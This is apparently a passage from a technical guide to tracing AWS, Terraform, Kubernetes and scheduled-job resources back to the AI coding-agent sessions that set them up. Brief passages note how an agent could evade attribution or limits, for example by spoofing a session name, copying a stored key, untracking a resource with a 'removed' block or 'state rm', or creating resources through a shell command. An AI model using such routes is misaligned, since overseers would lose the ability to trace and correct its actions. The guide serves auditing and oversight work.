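  "userName": "repo:wholesaler/orders:ref:refs/heads/main"
},
"requestParameters": {
  "roleArn": "arn:aws:iam::111122223333:role/deploy-prod",
  "roleSessionName": "GitHubActions"
}
```

Later entries, such as the one for the function, identify only the role session. They may have a `webIdFederationData` field, which can show that the credentials came from a GitHub login but not which run used it. To find the repository, the investigator has to match these entries to the login entry by the temporary key's ID or the session name.

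If the job uses a deployment environment, the subject contains the environment's name instead of the branch. For repositories created, renamed or transferred after 15 July 2026, the subject also includes permanent ID numbers, as in `repo:wholesaler@123456/orders@456789:ref:refs/heads/main`. An investigator who searches only for the form without IDs will miss logins from these repositories. GitHub added the IDs because a new owner could otherwise take over an abandoned name and produce the same subject.

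The simplest way to record the run is to put its ID in the session name. By default, AWS's tool for these logins names every session `GitHubActions`, and GitHub's sample workflow uses another fixed name. AWS suggests using the run ID instead. The entry for the function would then end in `deploy-prod/8841`, and run 8841 on GitHub would lead to the commit. Adding the attempt number would also distinguish re-runs.

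The session name is weaker evidence than the token because the workflow file sets it and AWS doesn't compare it with the run ID in the token. An agent that can edit the workflow file could make a run sign in under another run's number, although the edit would normally appear in the repository's history.

If every session has the same name, the investigator has to match the session to a pipeline run by time. The login entry gives the repository and the minute, and GitHub lists the runs that were active then. This works well for a company that deploys twice a day, but less well if several deployments overlap.

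AWS's login tool can also label a role session with the repository, workflow, actor, branch and commit, but not for OIDC logins. For those, the labels have to be in the token, and GitHub's *Configuring OpenID Connect in Amazon Web Services* notes that GitHub doesn't natively support them. Steele built an experimental service that turns the token's claims into labels, but a company using it would have another system to run and protect.

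GitHub lets administrators choose which claims go into the subject, and one of its examples adds the path of a shared workflow. AWS logs the subject, so the added claims should appear in the log too. The trust policy has to match the new format, or AWS may reject the login.

Since February 2026, AWS trust policies have been able to test more of GitHub's claims, including the workflow and the actor (AWS, 2026). If `deploy-prod` accepts only one workflow, a login to that role identifies the workflow responsible, provided the policy was already in force. But policies can test the new claims only at login, and the claims don't remain available in the role session. A test of `actor` would check Owen's account anyway, since he started the run by merging.

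GitLab works in a similar way, with merge requests in place of pull requests. Its job tokens identify the pipeline, the job, the commit and the user. The default subject again contains only the project and the branch or tag, so the session name must also include the pipeline's number.

### Pipelines that use a stored key

Some pipelines don't use the token exchange. The company stores an AWS user account's access key among the repository's secrets, and the pipeline signs its requests with that key. CloudTrail then has no login entry. If the wholesaler worked this way, the entry for the function would contain something like this:

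```
"userIdentity": {
  "type": "IAMUser",
  "accessKeyId": "AKIAEXAMPLE",
  "userName": "deploy-user"
}
```

The same user name and key ID appear for every run, and for every repository that shares the key. GitHub doesn't appear in the block, so the investigator has to find out where the company stored the key and then compare the request time with the list of runs.

A pipeline can also use the stored key only to assume a role, in which case AWS's login tool adds its labels, including the commit and the actor. This older method can therefore leave a more detailed record than an OIDC login with default settings. But the pipeline supplies the labels and GitHub doesn't sign them, so anyone with the key and permission to label sessions could write anything in them.

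AWS's *OIDC federation* strongly recommends against keeping long-term credentials in applications outside AWS, and uses GitHub Actions, GitHub's pipeline service, as its example. Such a key can be stolen, and it also makes tracing harder because it keeps working outside the pipeline until someone disables it. If S-417 had changed the workflow to copy the key elsewhere, later requests with that key would appear under `deploy-user` like any deployment, but no pipeline run would match them.

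## Who created a resource when the agent only wrote its configuration?

The cloud's log lists the pipeline's role as the resource's creator, but the evidence that an agent wrote the configuration is in the history of the configuration files. To use that history, an investigator has to find the lines of code that defined the resource.

The commit on the run's record identifies the version of the files that the run read. The lines that describe the resource may be much older, so that commit may not be the one that added them. However, the tools that turn files into resources also record which piece of code each resource belongs to.

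### From a Terraform file to a resource

Terraform, made by the company HashiCorp, is a widely used tool for infrastructure as code. It works out which requests will produce the resources that its files describe. Suppose session S-417 wrote this block, shortened here, for the wholesaler's export function:

```
resource "aws_lambda_function" "nightly_export" {
  function_name = "${var.prefix}-export"
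}
```

Terraform also keeps a state file, which lists the resources it manages. When the pipeline runs Terraform, it first checks the listed resources on AWS and updates the state. It then compares the state with the configuration files and produces a plan, which lists what to create, change or delete. Applying the plan sends the requests to AWS. The first plan after Owen's merge lists the function as new, because it is in the files but not in the state. Once the function exists, Terraform adds an entry like this one:

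```
"type": "aws_lambda_function",
"name": "nightly_export",
"instances": [ { "attributes": {
  "arn": "arn:aws:lambda:eu-west-1:111122223333:function:nightly-export"
} } ]
```

HashiCorp's *Purpose of Terraform State* lists this mapping from code to real resources as one of the main reasons the state file exists. Early Terraform prototypes used tags on the resources instead, but some resources and some cloud providers don't support tags.

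The investigator can follow the mapping backwards. Searching the state for the function's `arn` gives the block's type and name, and Git can then list the commits that added or removed that block, oldest first:

```
git log --reverse -S'"aws_lambda_function" "nightly_export"'
```

The first result should be S-417's commit, or the squash commit that replaced it, and its pull request leads to the session. The better-known `git blame` shows who last changed each line, so it would normally show Ruth if she had re-indented the file in the meantime.

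A plain text search of the repository for `nightly-export` would not find this block, because the block builds the name from a variable. The state contains the full name. HashiCorp's tutorial *Manage resources in Terraform state* points out the same difference for the name of a server's security group.

The state file doesn't record who wrote a block or which run applied it, but Terraform's output can supply the run. In the tutorial, Terraform prints a line for each new resource with the block's name and the resource's ID:

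```
aws_instance.example: Creation complete after 32s [id=i-05a8893f05c6a37be]
```

If the pipeline's log still contains such a line, that line ties the resource directly to the run, so the investigator doesn't need to match AWS logins to runs by time.

By default, Terraform stores its state in the directory where it runs, which in a pipeline is often on a temporary machine. HashiCorp recommends remote storage for teams, mainly so that everyone works from the same state. If that storage keeps old versions, an investigator can also look at earlier states.

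### Where the block's history can mislead

A **shared module** is a group of blocks that several configurations can reuse. Suppose Owen wrote a module named `storage`, twelve configurations use it, and S-417 adds an access key to it. Each configuration that adopts the new version gets a key the next time someone applies it. In the state, the key's address might be `module.storage.aws_iam_access_key.sync`. The `module.storage` part leads to the line that calls the module, which a person may have written years ago. The rest leads to the block inside the module, whose history leads to S-417. If the module has its own repository, S-417's commit won't appear in the history of the repository that the pipeline deployed, so the investigator has to find out which version of the module the run used and search the module's repository. The agent is responsible for the keys but not for everything else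 in the twelve configurations.

Suppose Owen merges S-417's change, but the deployment fails and nobody restarts it. Three weeks later, Ruth changes a timeout in another file, and her run creates the function from S-417's change. This happens because Terraform compares the files with the state, not with the previous commit, so any run creates whatever is still missing. The run's commit and its `actor` both point to Ruth. The investigator can catch this by checking whether Ruth's commit changed the function's block. If it didn't, the block's own history is more likely to show who wrote the configuration.

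Some configuration changes require Terraform to replace a resource, which means destroying it and creating a new one. A user can also request a replacement with the `-replace` option, without editing any file. In HashiCorp's tutorial, this option replaces server `i-05a8893f05c6a37be` with `i-0c517d96d291b7e26` under the same block name. The current state then contains only the new ID, so an investigator with an old ID from a security alert needs an earlier version of the state or the output of the run that replaced the server. The block's commit history shows who wrote the server's configuration, but not who requested the replacement, because using `-replace` doesn't require a commit.

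If someone deletes a resource's block from the Terraform configuration, the state keeps its entry, and the next plan includes destroying the resource. Until someone applies that plan, the resource exists without any code in the current files, although Git still has the old version. A user can also add a `removed` block with `destroy = false`, which makes Terraform drop the resource from the state but leave it running. An agent might do this to get past a deletion that keeps failing. The `removed` block leaves a commit, and Terraform's output includes the ID of the resource it stopped tracking. The command `terraform state rm` has the same effect without a commit, so the investigator may have only old state versions and CloudTrail. Another command moves an entry to a different state file, so it helps to search all of them.

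Terraform can **import** a resource that it didn't create. Suppose Ruth finds the unexplained export bucket a month later and asks the agent to bring it under Terraform. A new session, S-530, writes a block for the bucket and imports it. The block's history leads to S-530, but CloudTrail shows that `export-role` created the bucket a month earlier. If a resource is older than its block, either something else created the resource or someone has since renamed the block.

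A resource can also appear to have two authors if it is imported into Terraform more than once. HashiCorp guarantees a one-to-one mapping only for resources that Terraform creates, and relies on users to import each existing resource only once.

### CloudFormation stacks and service roles

AWS's own tool, CloudFormation, has the same parts under different names. The configuration file is called a template, and the resources created from it are called a stack. Each resource has a logical ID, which is its name in the template, and a physical ID, which is its name on AWS. CloudFormation stores the mapping between the two, so the company doesn't have to keep a state file. An investigator can use the resource's physical ID to look up the stack, find the logical ID, and search the template's version history for that logical ID. The stack keeps a copy of the template but doesn't record which commit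 it came from.

The optional role that replaces the caller in the log entries for new resources is called a service role. According to AWS's *CloudFormation service role*, CloudFormation uses this role for every operation on the stack, whoever starts it, and nobody can detach it from the stack. If S-417 had created a stack with a service role in March and Ruth had added a server to it in June, the entries for the agent's resources and for Ruth's server would show the same role. To separate them, the investigator has to find the `CreateStack` and `UpdateStack` requests, which the agent and Ruth sent under their own identities. The `describe-stacks` command shows the service role as `RoleARN`, according to a troubleshooting answer from AWS, and an empty value means that CloudFormation used the caller's credentials.

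The role also makes an agent's permissions a poor test of what it could have created. AWS's *Service roles for CloudFormation* explains that the caller needs permission to pass the role to CloudFormation, but not to create the resources in the template. An agent that can't create a server directly may therefore still be able to create one through a stack. AWS recommends using a service role partly because it can force people to make every change through templates, which also helps with tracing if the company keeps the templates in a repository.

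### Controllers that keep creating objects

Terraform makes changes only when a person or program runs it. Kubernetes, a system for running software in containers across many machines, works continuously. Its controllers are programs that repeatedly compare the desired state with the actual one and create whatever is missing.

Suppose S-417 writes a file for a Deployment named `order-status`, which specifies three copies of a small web service. The pipeline submits the file to the cluster. One controller creates a ReplicaSet, an object that keeps a given number of copies running. A second controller creates three Pods, which hold the running containers. If a Pod fails six weeks later, the second controller creates a replacement.

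| Object | Principal in the Kubernetes audit log | Owner on the object |
|---|---|---|
| Deployment | The pipeline's account | None |
| ReplicaSet | `deployment-controller` | The Deployment |
| Pod | `replicaset-controller` | The ReplicaSet |

Kubernetes' *Using RBAC Authorization* says the built-in controllers have separate accounts, and therefore separate names, only if an administrator starts them with the option `--use-service-account-credentials`. Otherwise they all share one credential. The option is off by default, according to Tenable's security check *1.3.3 Ensure that the --use-service-account-credentials argument is set to true*.

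The last column of the table comes from `ownerReferences`, a field that holds the owner's name and unique ID. Kubernetes fills it in automatically for these objects, so an investigator can trace a Pod to its ReplicaSet and then to the Deployment. The unique ID shows whether an existing Deployment is the original or a later one with the same name. The chain stops at the Deployment because the field records an object's owner, not who submitted the object. Kubernetes' *Owners and Dependents* adds that users can edit the field by hand, and that an owner can't be in a different namespace (a named division of the cluster) from the object it owns. An administrator can also delete a Deployment and leave its dependents running, and the investigator then can't look up the owner in the cluster.

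A second field, `managedFields`, records which program last set each part of an object, and when. A shortened entry for the Deployment could look like this:

```
managedFields:
- manager: kubectl
  operation: Apply
  time: "2026-03-03T15:12:00Z"
```

The manager here is `kubectl`, the standard command-line tool, which uses its own name by default no matter who runs it. A pipeline could supply `S-417` instead, but nothing ties that name to the account that signed in. Kubernetes' *Server-Side Apply* explains that a program that changes a value becomes its manager, and a manager with no values left disappears from the list. The field therefore isn't a history, since S-417's number would disappear if other programs overwrote everything it had set. The field can still help an investigator notice that something other than the deployment tool has changed an object. The investigator has to request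 it with `--show-managed-fields`, because `kubectl` normally hides it.

The Kubernetes audit log is separate from the cloud provider's log and records requests to the cluster. Its `user` field holds the account that signed in, and `impersonatedUser` holds the account it was acting as, if any. If the pipeline impersonated the agent's account when it submitted the Deployment, the entry would show both accounts. The entries for the ReplicaSet and the Pods would still show only controllers. The log also includes `userAgent`, the client's description of itself, which Kubernetes' *kube-apiserver Audit Configuration (v1)* warns readers not to trust.

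How much the log preserves depends on its policy file. Kubernetes' *Auditing* explains that the server logs nothing without one. At the `Metadata` level, an entry shows who asked for what kind of object and when, but not the object itself. An entry for a new Pod may even lack the Pod's name, because the server generates the name while handling the request. At the `Request` level, the entry includes the submitted object:

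```
"verb": "create",
"user": { "username":
  "system:serviceaccount:kube-system:replicaset-controller" },
"requestObject": { "metadata": {
  "generateName": "order-status-7c9d-",
  "ownerReferences": [
    { "kind": "ReplicaSet", "name": "order-status-7c9d" } ]
} }
```

The owner is now in the log, so the link remains after the Pod is gone. `RequestResponse`, the most detailed level, adds the finished object with its full name and unique ID. The log can still have gaps, because a server that sends entries to an outside system in batches drops some if they arrive faster than it can pass them on.

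### Tools that apply whatever a repository contains

In the Kubernetes example, a pipeline pushed the file to the cluster. Many companies instead run a tool inside the cluster that watches a repository and applies the configuration it finds there. No outside pipeline signs in to the cluster, so there may be no deployment run to look up.

Flux is one such tool. By default it applies files under a cluster administrator's account, according to Flux's *Kustomization*, so the audit log may show the same account for every team's objects. But Flux reports the commit it applied, in the form `Applied revision: master@sha1:450796…`. This is the latest commit it applied, not necessarily the one that introduced the object. An optional setting, `originAnnotations`, adds the path of the source file to each object:

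```
config.kubernetes.io/origin: |
  path: apps/order-status.yaml
```

If the investigator has the path, they can search the file's history to find S-417's commit. Otherwise, they have to search the repository for the object's name, which Flux may have changed by adding a prefix or suffix.

Flux also corrects differences between the cluster and the repository at a regular interval. If an administrator deletes the Deployment by mistake, Flux creates it again with a new unique ID, although nobody has committed anything. An object can also remain in the cluster after someone removes its file from the repository, because Flux deletes it only if the company has turned on pruning.

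The repository may not contain the whole description, because Flux can fill in variables from settings stored in the cluster. An agent with access to those settings could change what Flux creates without making a commit. The change to the settings should appear in the audit log instead.

Argo CD, a similar tool, marks each object with the application it belongs to, which is Argo CD's name for a set of files that it deploys together. Argo CD's *Resource Tracking* gives this example:

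```
argocd.argoproj.io/tracking-id: my-app:apps/Deployment:default/my-deployment
```

The application's settings identify the repository and folder to search. Argo CD can also record the name of the user who started a deployment, but it marks an automatic deployment only as automatic.

Some companies use a label with just the application's name instead. This is weaker evidence because other tools write to the same label. Red Hat describes cases where Argo CD treated objects as its own, although they weren't in Git, because something else had copied the label onto them. The longer mark avoids this mistake because it includes the original object's type, namespace and name, so it won't match if it's copied to an object with a different name or namespace.

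### What ownership tools leave out

Several companies sell tools that work out who is responsible for a cloud resource, and an investigator might try one before reading any code. Datadog, a monitoring software company, documents how its Ownership Agent ranks the evidence. Owner tags come first, followed by the customer's own rules, a catalogue of services, and then the creator recorded in the cloud's audit log. Container and host details and naming patterns rank lower. Datadog excludes automation accounts and pipeline principals from the audit-log evidence.

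This makes sense for finding an owner, since nobody can ask `deploy-prod` to fix a security problem. But it probably means the audit log wouldn't help with `nightly-export`, and code history isn't on Datadog's list. The tool might still suggest the right team based on a tag or a name, but that wouldn't show how the function was created.

An investigator can also infer ownership from code by tracing the resource to its configuration block and then to the people who wrote and approved that block. The system that Gilat and colleagues tested used pull requests and commits in this way. Anyone who adapts it to trace agents should check how it treats commit authors. If it also discards automation accounts from commits, it will drop `coding-agent` and keep Ruth, the co-author. Ruth may well be the right owner, but the result would no longer show that an agent wrote the code.

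## How are scheduled jobs and serverless functions tied to the agent that set them up?

An investigator ties a scheduled job or serverless function to an agent through the definition of the job or function (its code, trigger and role). The agent may have supplied that definition months before a run creates a resource, and nothing calls the agent again in that time. The log entries from the night the wholesaler's export function creates a bucket don't lead to session S-417, so the investigator needs the older entries that show who set up the function.

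Starting from the bucket, the method has four steps:

1. Find the log entry for the bucket's creation and read which role made the request. Here it is `export-role`.
2. Find the function or job that held the role's credentials at the time. Here it is `nightly-export`.
3. Find the events that created or last changed the function's code, its trigger and its role before the bucket appeared.
4. Trace each of those events to an agent or a person. Here the pipeline created the function, so the trail continues through the pipeline run to S-417's commit.

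The third step can have several answers, because different people and agents may have supplied the code, the trigger and the role.

### From the role to the function

A Lambda function runs under a role that AWS calls its execution role, and Lambda passes the role's temporary credentials to the function's code. Several functions can share one execution role, so the role alone may not identify the function. The session name usually does, but Elastic notes that it can contain a request ID instead of the function's name.

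CloudTrail now has a more direct field, `inScopeOf`, which ties a request to a particular function. The bucket's entry could look like this:

```
"userIdentity": {
  "type": "AssumedRole",
  "arn": "arn:aws:sts::111122223333:assumed-role/export-role/nightly-export",
  "inScopeOf": {
    "issuerType": "AWS::Lambda::Function",
    "credentialsIssuedTo":
      "arn:aws:lambda:eu-west-1:111122223333:function:nightly-export"
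  }
}
```

In CloudTrail's `inScopeOf` field, `credentialsIssuedTo` identifies the resource whose environment received the credentials, and `issuerType` gives that resource's type. The field can also contain a `sourceArn`, which AWS defines as the resource that invoked a request from one service to another, along with the ID of the account that owns that resource.

`inScopeOf` is optional, so its absence doesn't show that the request came from somewhere else. AWS added it on 29 October 2024, according to AWS's *Document history*, and older entries don't have it.

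Lambda itself makes some of the requests under a function's execution role. According to AWS's *Using source function ARN to control function access behavior*, Lambda attaches the function's identifier to the credentials for requests from inside the function's environment, but not when it uses the same role to read a queue for the function, decrypt the function's settings or create a network interface. If a network interface was created under `export-role`, Lambda may therefore have created it because of how somebody configured the function.

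Conversely, someone could copy the credentials out of the function and use them elsewhere. The entry might then still identify `nightly-export`, although its code never made the request. Sophos' *Detecting the Use of Stolen AWS Lambda Credentials* describes a check for this, developed by researchers at Secureworks, which Sophos has since bought. When Lambda sets up a new environment for a function, it normally creates a log stream to hold the function's output. The entry for that step, `CreateLogStream`, contains the environment's network address and the ID of the temporary key. If a later request uses the same key from an unfamiliar address, someone may have stolen the credentials. However, the address can also change without any theft if the function is connected to the customer's private network.

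For requests that are too old to have `inScopeOf`, the investigator can match the key ID in the bucket's entry to a `CreateLogStream` entry, whose log group name usually includes the function's name. The researchers found one key ID on two different roles eleven days apart, so the investigator should match the role as well as the key ID.

### From the function to its definition

The next step is to search CloudTrail for events that changed the function. AWS adds dates and version numbers to the names of many Lambda events, so an exact search for `CreateFunction` may find nothing.

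| What changed | Event name in CloudTrail | What AWS omits |
|---|---|---|
| The function is new | `CreateFunction20150331` | Uploaded code and environment variables |
| Its code | `UpdateFunctionCode20150331v2` | Uploaded code |
| Its settings | `UpdateFunctionConfiguration20150331v2` | Environment variables |
| Who may invoke it | `AddPermission20150331v2` | No stated omission |
| Its link to a queue or stream | `CreateEventSourceMapping20150331` | No stated omission |

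The log can show who replaced a function's code but not what the new code does. The investigator has to get the code from the repository or the function itself. Lambda's response to an update includes a hash of the new code package. If the log entry contains that hash, the investigator can check whether a copy of the code matches the one uploaded in that update.

The missing environment variables also matter, because the code reads these settings when it runs. If `nightly-export` took the name of a user account from one of them, someone could make it create keys for a different account without changing the code. CloudTrail would record that the configuration changed, but not the old or new value.

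Whoever creates a function also chooses its execution role, which requires the `iam:PassRole` permission. AWS notes that `PassRole` is only a permission, so using it creates no log entry of its own. The role appears instead in the entry for the function's creation. An investigator who searches the log only for `PassRole` might therefore wrongly conclude that nobody passed a role. For most services, the user passes the role once, during setup, so the relevant entry can be as old as the job.

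The role's permissions can change after S-417 chooses it. `export-role` may have been able only to write files at that point, and an administrator may have allowed the role to create access keys a month later. The entries for changes to the role's policies show when the role gained that permission and under which principal.

The schedule belongs to another AWS service, EventBridge Scheduler, where its creation appears as `CreateSchedule`. In the wholesaler's case, the same pipeline run created the function and the schedule, so both trace to the same commit. If the two entries trace to different runs, the investigator has to follow each one.

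### When the log has no record of the function running

Most CloudTrail entries are either management events or data events. Management events are operations on the resources themselves, such as creating a function, a bucket or an access key, and CloudTrail logs them by default. Data events are operations on or in a resource, such as running a function or writing a file to a bucket. AWS's *Understanding CloudTrail events* notes that data events are often numerous. CloudTrail doesn't log most of them unless the customer turns on logging for them and pays for it.

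Lambda's `Invoke` operation, which runs a function, is a data event. If the wholesaler never turned on data events for Lambda, it has no `Invoke` entries, even if `nightly-export` has run every night since March. Turning them on now won't create entries for past runs. An investigator should check which data events the company was collecting at the time before treating a missing `Invoke` entry as evidence that a function didn't run.

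Management events can fill part of the gap. Lambda keeps a function's environment for a while after it runs and may reuse it. A run that needs a new environment is a cold start, and each cold start leaves an `AssumeRole` entry and usually a `CreateLogStream` entry, according to Sophos. AWS keeps the underlying machines for at most 14 hours, so a job that runs once every 24 hours should start cold each time. The wholesaler could therefore probably count the nights on which its function ran. A busy function reuses its environment, so the entries would give only a minimum number of runs.

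The first run can leave an extra trace, because if the function has no log group yet, the first `CreateLogStream` request fails and Lambda then sends a `CreateLogGroup` request. All of this relies on behaviour that AWS doesn't document and could change. These entries may be missing if the role isn't allowed to write logs.

If the company has `Invoke` entries, they can show what started the function. Elastic's detection rule *AWS Lambda Function Invoked by an Unusual Principal* (2026) detects people and programs that invoke functions directly. It relies on the `invokedBy` field, which is present when a trigger started the function and absent from direct invocations. The rule also excludes roles whose names begin with `Amazon_EventBridge_Scheduler_LAMBDA_`, which suggests that an invocation by EventBridge Scheduler can look like a direct one. An unfamiliar role in an `Invoke` entry may therefore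 just belong to the schedule.

An entry may also arrive late. AWS's *CloudTrail record contents for management, data, and network activity events* describes an `addendum` field that gives the reason for a delay, such as an outage, or supplies information missing from an earlier entry. If an investigation starts within hours of an incident, it's worth repeating the search the next day.

### Functions that an event starts

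Many functions start when a file arrives in a bucket, a message arrives in a queue, or another service publishes an event, rather than on a schedule. An agent can therefore trigger a function it didn't help set up. Suppose Owen wrote a function years ago that creates a database whenever someone uploads a file to a certain bucket. If S-417 uploads a file there, the agent causes a database to be created, but the history of the function and its trigger leads only to Owen.

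To find the agent, the investigator needs to know which event started the function. CloudTrail may not have recorded the upload, because writing a file to a bucket is a data event. The message that the function received may still identify it. Some AWS triggers supply more than others:

| Trigger | Identifier in the message | Causes in one invocation |
|---|---|---|
| A file arrives in an S3 bucket | The upload's request ID and the uploader's principal ID | Normally one |
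| A message arrives in an SQS queue | The message ID and the sender's ID | Up to 10 by default, or more if configured |
| An event matches a rule on an EventBridge bus | The event's ID | One |
| A Step Functions workflow reaches a step | None, unless the workflow's author adds the execution ID | One step of one execution |

The S3 notification is the most useful of these. If S-417 uploaded the file through a role session named after it, the principal ID contains the session number. If the company also logs data events for the bucket, investigators can use the request ID to find the upload's CloudTrail entry, which contains the same ID.

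A queue makes the link less certain because Lambda can pass several messages to the function at once. Suppose a batch contains ten messages, nine from the wholesaler's website and one from the agent, and the function creates one bucket. The `CreateBucket` entry identifies the function but not the message that led to the bucket. The investigator may be able to identify the message from the function's own log if the code recorded each message ID as it worked. Otherwise, the investigator can say only that the agent's message was one of ten possible causes.

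One message can also contain another. If S3 sends a notification to a queue, the queue's sender ID identifies S3, while the uploader's ID is in the notification inside the message. The investigator should therefore read the message's contents before concluding that a service was the original sender. This usually requires a saved copy of the message, because CloudTrail's entry for an invocation doesn't include its contents.

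Workflow engines, which run a series of steps in order, are easier to investigate because they keep a history of each execution. Step Functions records the input and result of each step in its standard workflows. Lambda now keeps a similar history for what it calls durable executions, and AWS lists a separate permission for viewing it. The history can link a step that created a server to the start of the workflow, even if the steps ran under different roles. The investigator then has to find out who started that execution and who wrote the workflow.

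### Who appears as the actor of a timed GitHub workflow

GitHub can also start a pipeline run at a set time. Suppose session S-480 adds a workflow that creates a fresh test database every Monday at 5:30 in the morning, UTC:

```
on:
  schedule:
    - cron: '30 5 * * 1'
```

The last line uses cron syntax, a compact notation for times. Nobody starts the Monday runs, but GitHub still shows a user as their `actor`, and that user can change even if the workflow stays the same.

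Scheduled workflows run only on the repository's default branch. If Ruth changes the default branch in May, GitHub shows her as the actor of the scheduled runs from then on, even though the workflow, schedule and databases haven't changed since S-480 set them up and she may never have opened the file.

Reactivating a workflow can change the actor too. GitHub disables scheduled workflows in a public repository after 60 days without activity. If a user with write access then commits a change to the cron line, GitHub reactivates the workflow and makes that user the actor. An agent could therefore become the actor for a workflow that a person wrote. An investigator would then see the agent's name on every run, even though the agent changed only the schedule.

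Notifications follow slightly different rules. GitHub's *Notifications for workflow runs* says they go first to the user who created the workflow, then to anyone who later changes the cron line or re-enables the workflow. It doesn't mention changing the default branch, so Ruth could be the actor while someone else receives the emails about failed runs.

The actor also affects whether the workflow keeps running. Removing a user from the organization doesn't stop timed workflows that have that user as their actor, but suspending the user's account does if the company manages its employees' GitHub accounts centrally. If the wholesaler managed its accounts this way, suspending `coding-agent` would stop the timed workflows that had the agent as their actor, but not the Monday databases, because Ruth is now the actor there.

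The cron line is a better starting point than the actor. A scheduled run's event data includes the cron line that triggered it, which helps if the workflow has several. GitHub (2022) added the repository, organization and enterprise to this data, but not the author of the schedule. To find the commit that introduced the schedule, the investigator can search the workflow file's history for the cron line, as for a Terraform block. The steps that create the database need a separate search, because someone else may have added them later.

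Allowing for delays helps when matching a run to an AWS login. GitHub warns that scheduled runs can start late when demand is high, especially at the start of an hour, and that it may drop some.

An agent can now run on a schedule. GitHub's *Schedule and automate tasks with Copilot cloud agent* (2026) introduces automations, in which the agent repeats a task, such as looking for failing tests each night and opening a draft pull request with a fix. If such a fix creates a server, that night's agent session wrote the code, but its instructions came from the automation. The investigator therefore has to find out both which session wrote the fix and who set up the automation.

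### A function with three authors

Suppose the wholesaler finds 300 new storage buckets in July, all created by a function named `invoice-sorter`. CloudTrail contains these entries:

| Date | Event | Principal |
|---|---|---|
| 14 April | `CreateFunction20150331` | `deploy-prod/9120` |
| 20 May | `UpdateFunctionCode20150331v2` | `developer/ruth` |
| 9 June | `CreateEventSourceMapping20150331` | `deploy-prod/9377` |
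| From 9 June | `CreateBucket`, 300 times | `sorter-role/invoice-sorter` |

Pipeline run 9120 leads to a commit by agent session S-455, which is good evidence that the agent wrote the original function. The April entry also shows that the function received `sorter-role`, and the commit shows whether the agent chose that role. But neither record shows that the agent's code created the buckets, because someone replaced that code in May, before the first bucket appeared.

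The May entry shows that someone using Ruth's role session, either Ruth or an agent on her laptop with her credentials, uploaded a new code package. The entry would look much the same for a one-line change as for a full rewrite. To find out what changed, the investigator can download the function's current code, compare its hash with the one from May, and then compare the code with S-455's version in Git. If the agent's version created one bucket for each customer and Ruth's creates one for each invoice, her change explains the 300 buckets. If the relevant lines are the same in both versions, the agent wrote them and Ruth only kept them.

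Run 9377 leads to a commit by Owen, who connected the function to the queue of new invoices. The buckets began to appear the same day, which suggests that his trigger made the function run. The company didn't log `Invoke` events, so the investigator looks for cold starts before 9 June and finds one, a few minutes after Ruth's upload. That was probably a test, and it created no bucket, perhaps because it contained no invoice.

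The function also needed permission to create buckets. If `sorter-role` had that permission in April, whoever wrote the role's policy allowed this from the start. If an administrator added it in June because Owen's new trigger kept failing, a fourth person made the buckets possible, and that change is recorded in the role's history, not the function's.

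## How are resources made by child agents traced to the parent agent?

An investigator traces a child agent's resources to the parent mainly through the execution trace, a record that agent software keeps of its own steps. A child agent is one that another agent started or gave work to. The cloud's log rarely shows this relationship, because it records either one principal for both agents or only the child's.

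Suppose Ruth asks the wholesaler's agent for somewhere to keep photographs of returned goods, and the agent splits the job in session S-602. One child agent creates a bucket, `returns-photos`, and another sets up a queue for the warehouse's uploads. In this version of the example, S-602 accesses AWS through `agent-role`. Which records tie the bucket to S-602 depends on how the child agent got its work.

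### How a child agent starts and whose credentials it holds

S-602 can start the child inside its own process, where the child is usually called a subagent and uses whatever credentials the process has. Anthropic says that the built-in subagents in its coding agent, Claude Code, inherit the permission rules of the parent's conversation, though most have fewer tools. *AuthorityLens* (2026) describes something similar in OpenCode, another coding agent. By default, an OpenCode child can't start children of its own, so an investigator has only one generation to search. But a child's restrictions can be misleading, because some OpenCode children that can't use the editing tool can still create a bucket with one shell command.

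S-602 can also launch the child as a separate program. A program started from the agent's shell normally inherits the shell's settings, including any AWS keys, so the child has a copy of the parent's credentials. A child that runs as a cloud job normally has its own role. The log entry for starting the job shows the parent, but the job's later requests appear under the job's role, as with a Lambda function.

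The child may instead be a service that another company runs. It has its own credentials and may work in an account whose logs the wholesaler can't see. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that an agent called through A2A, a protocol for communication between agents, log the caller's verified identity, the task, the permissions granted and the identifier of the calling step. If that company keeps such a record and is willing to share it, the wholesaler could use the identifier to match the record to S-602's trace.

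Finally, S-602 might delegate work without starting anything. It could write "create a bucket for the photographs" in a GitHub issue, and an agent that is already running could pick up the work with its existing credentials.

| How the child gets its work | Credentials it usually holds | What the cloud's log can distinguish |
|---|---|---|
| Inside the parent's process | The parent's | Usually nothing between the two |
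| As a program launched from the parent's shell | A copy of the parent's | Usually nothing between the two |
| As a separate cloud job | Its own role | The parent when the job starts, then only the job's role |
| As a service run by someone else | The service's own | The service, if it works in the customer's account |
| Through a file, issue or message | Whatever it already had | Only the agent that picked up the work |

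### Shared identities and missing parents

If S-602 and its children share a role session, CloudTrail records `agent-role/S-602` as the creator of both the bucket and the queue. This makes the parent easier to find, because its session number is in the entry. But the log doesn't identify which of the three agents created the bucket, which matters if only one child read a malicious document and the company wants to keep the other child's work.

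If the child has its own identity, the log shows which agent created the bucket but may contain nothing about S-602. Microsoft says that Entra's audit logs, for example, don't distinguish agents by default. An agent's own identity appears as a service principal, the usual identity for software, and an agent's user account appears as a user. Microsoft has since added fields for the agent's type, application and blueprint (the template for its identity). These help an investigator recognise the child as an agent, but none of them identifies the agent that started it.

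Giving each agent its own identity therefore makes it easier to tell which agent created a resource, but harder to find that agent's parent. On AWS, source identity can still record S-602 if the child assumes its role from the parent's role session, but it doesn't link the child to the parent if the child signs in separately. Tokens that list each delegate could record both agents.

### What an execution trace contains

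OpenAI's guide *Tracing* describes a trace as the steps within one turn of an agent's work. Each step is a span, with a start time, an end time and a parent. A span can cover an agent's whole contribution, one model response or one tool call.

In OpenAI's example from a recorded session, a root agent made two `spawn_agent_call` requests, which started two subagents. One subagent ran a command, and the other fetched documents. The turn lasted 97 seconds and produced 3 agent spans, 11 model responses and 10 tool calls. If S-602 had such a trace, an investigator could find the command that created the bucket, see which child ran it, and follow the parent links up to the root agent.

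The two subagents in OpenAI's example were working at the same time. If S-602's children also overlapped and shared one role session, the CloudTrail timestamp might not show which of them created the bucket. The investigator would then need the contents of their tool calls.

Claude Code records the relationship through identifiers. Going by the fields in Anthropic's *Monitoring*, a shortened span for the command could look like this:

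```
claude_code.tool
  session.id: S-602
  agent_id: child-a
  tool_use_id: call-31
  full_command: aws s3 mb s3://returns-photos
```

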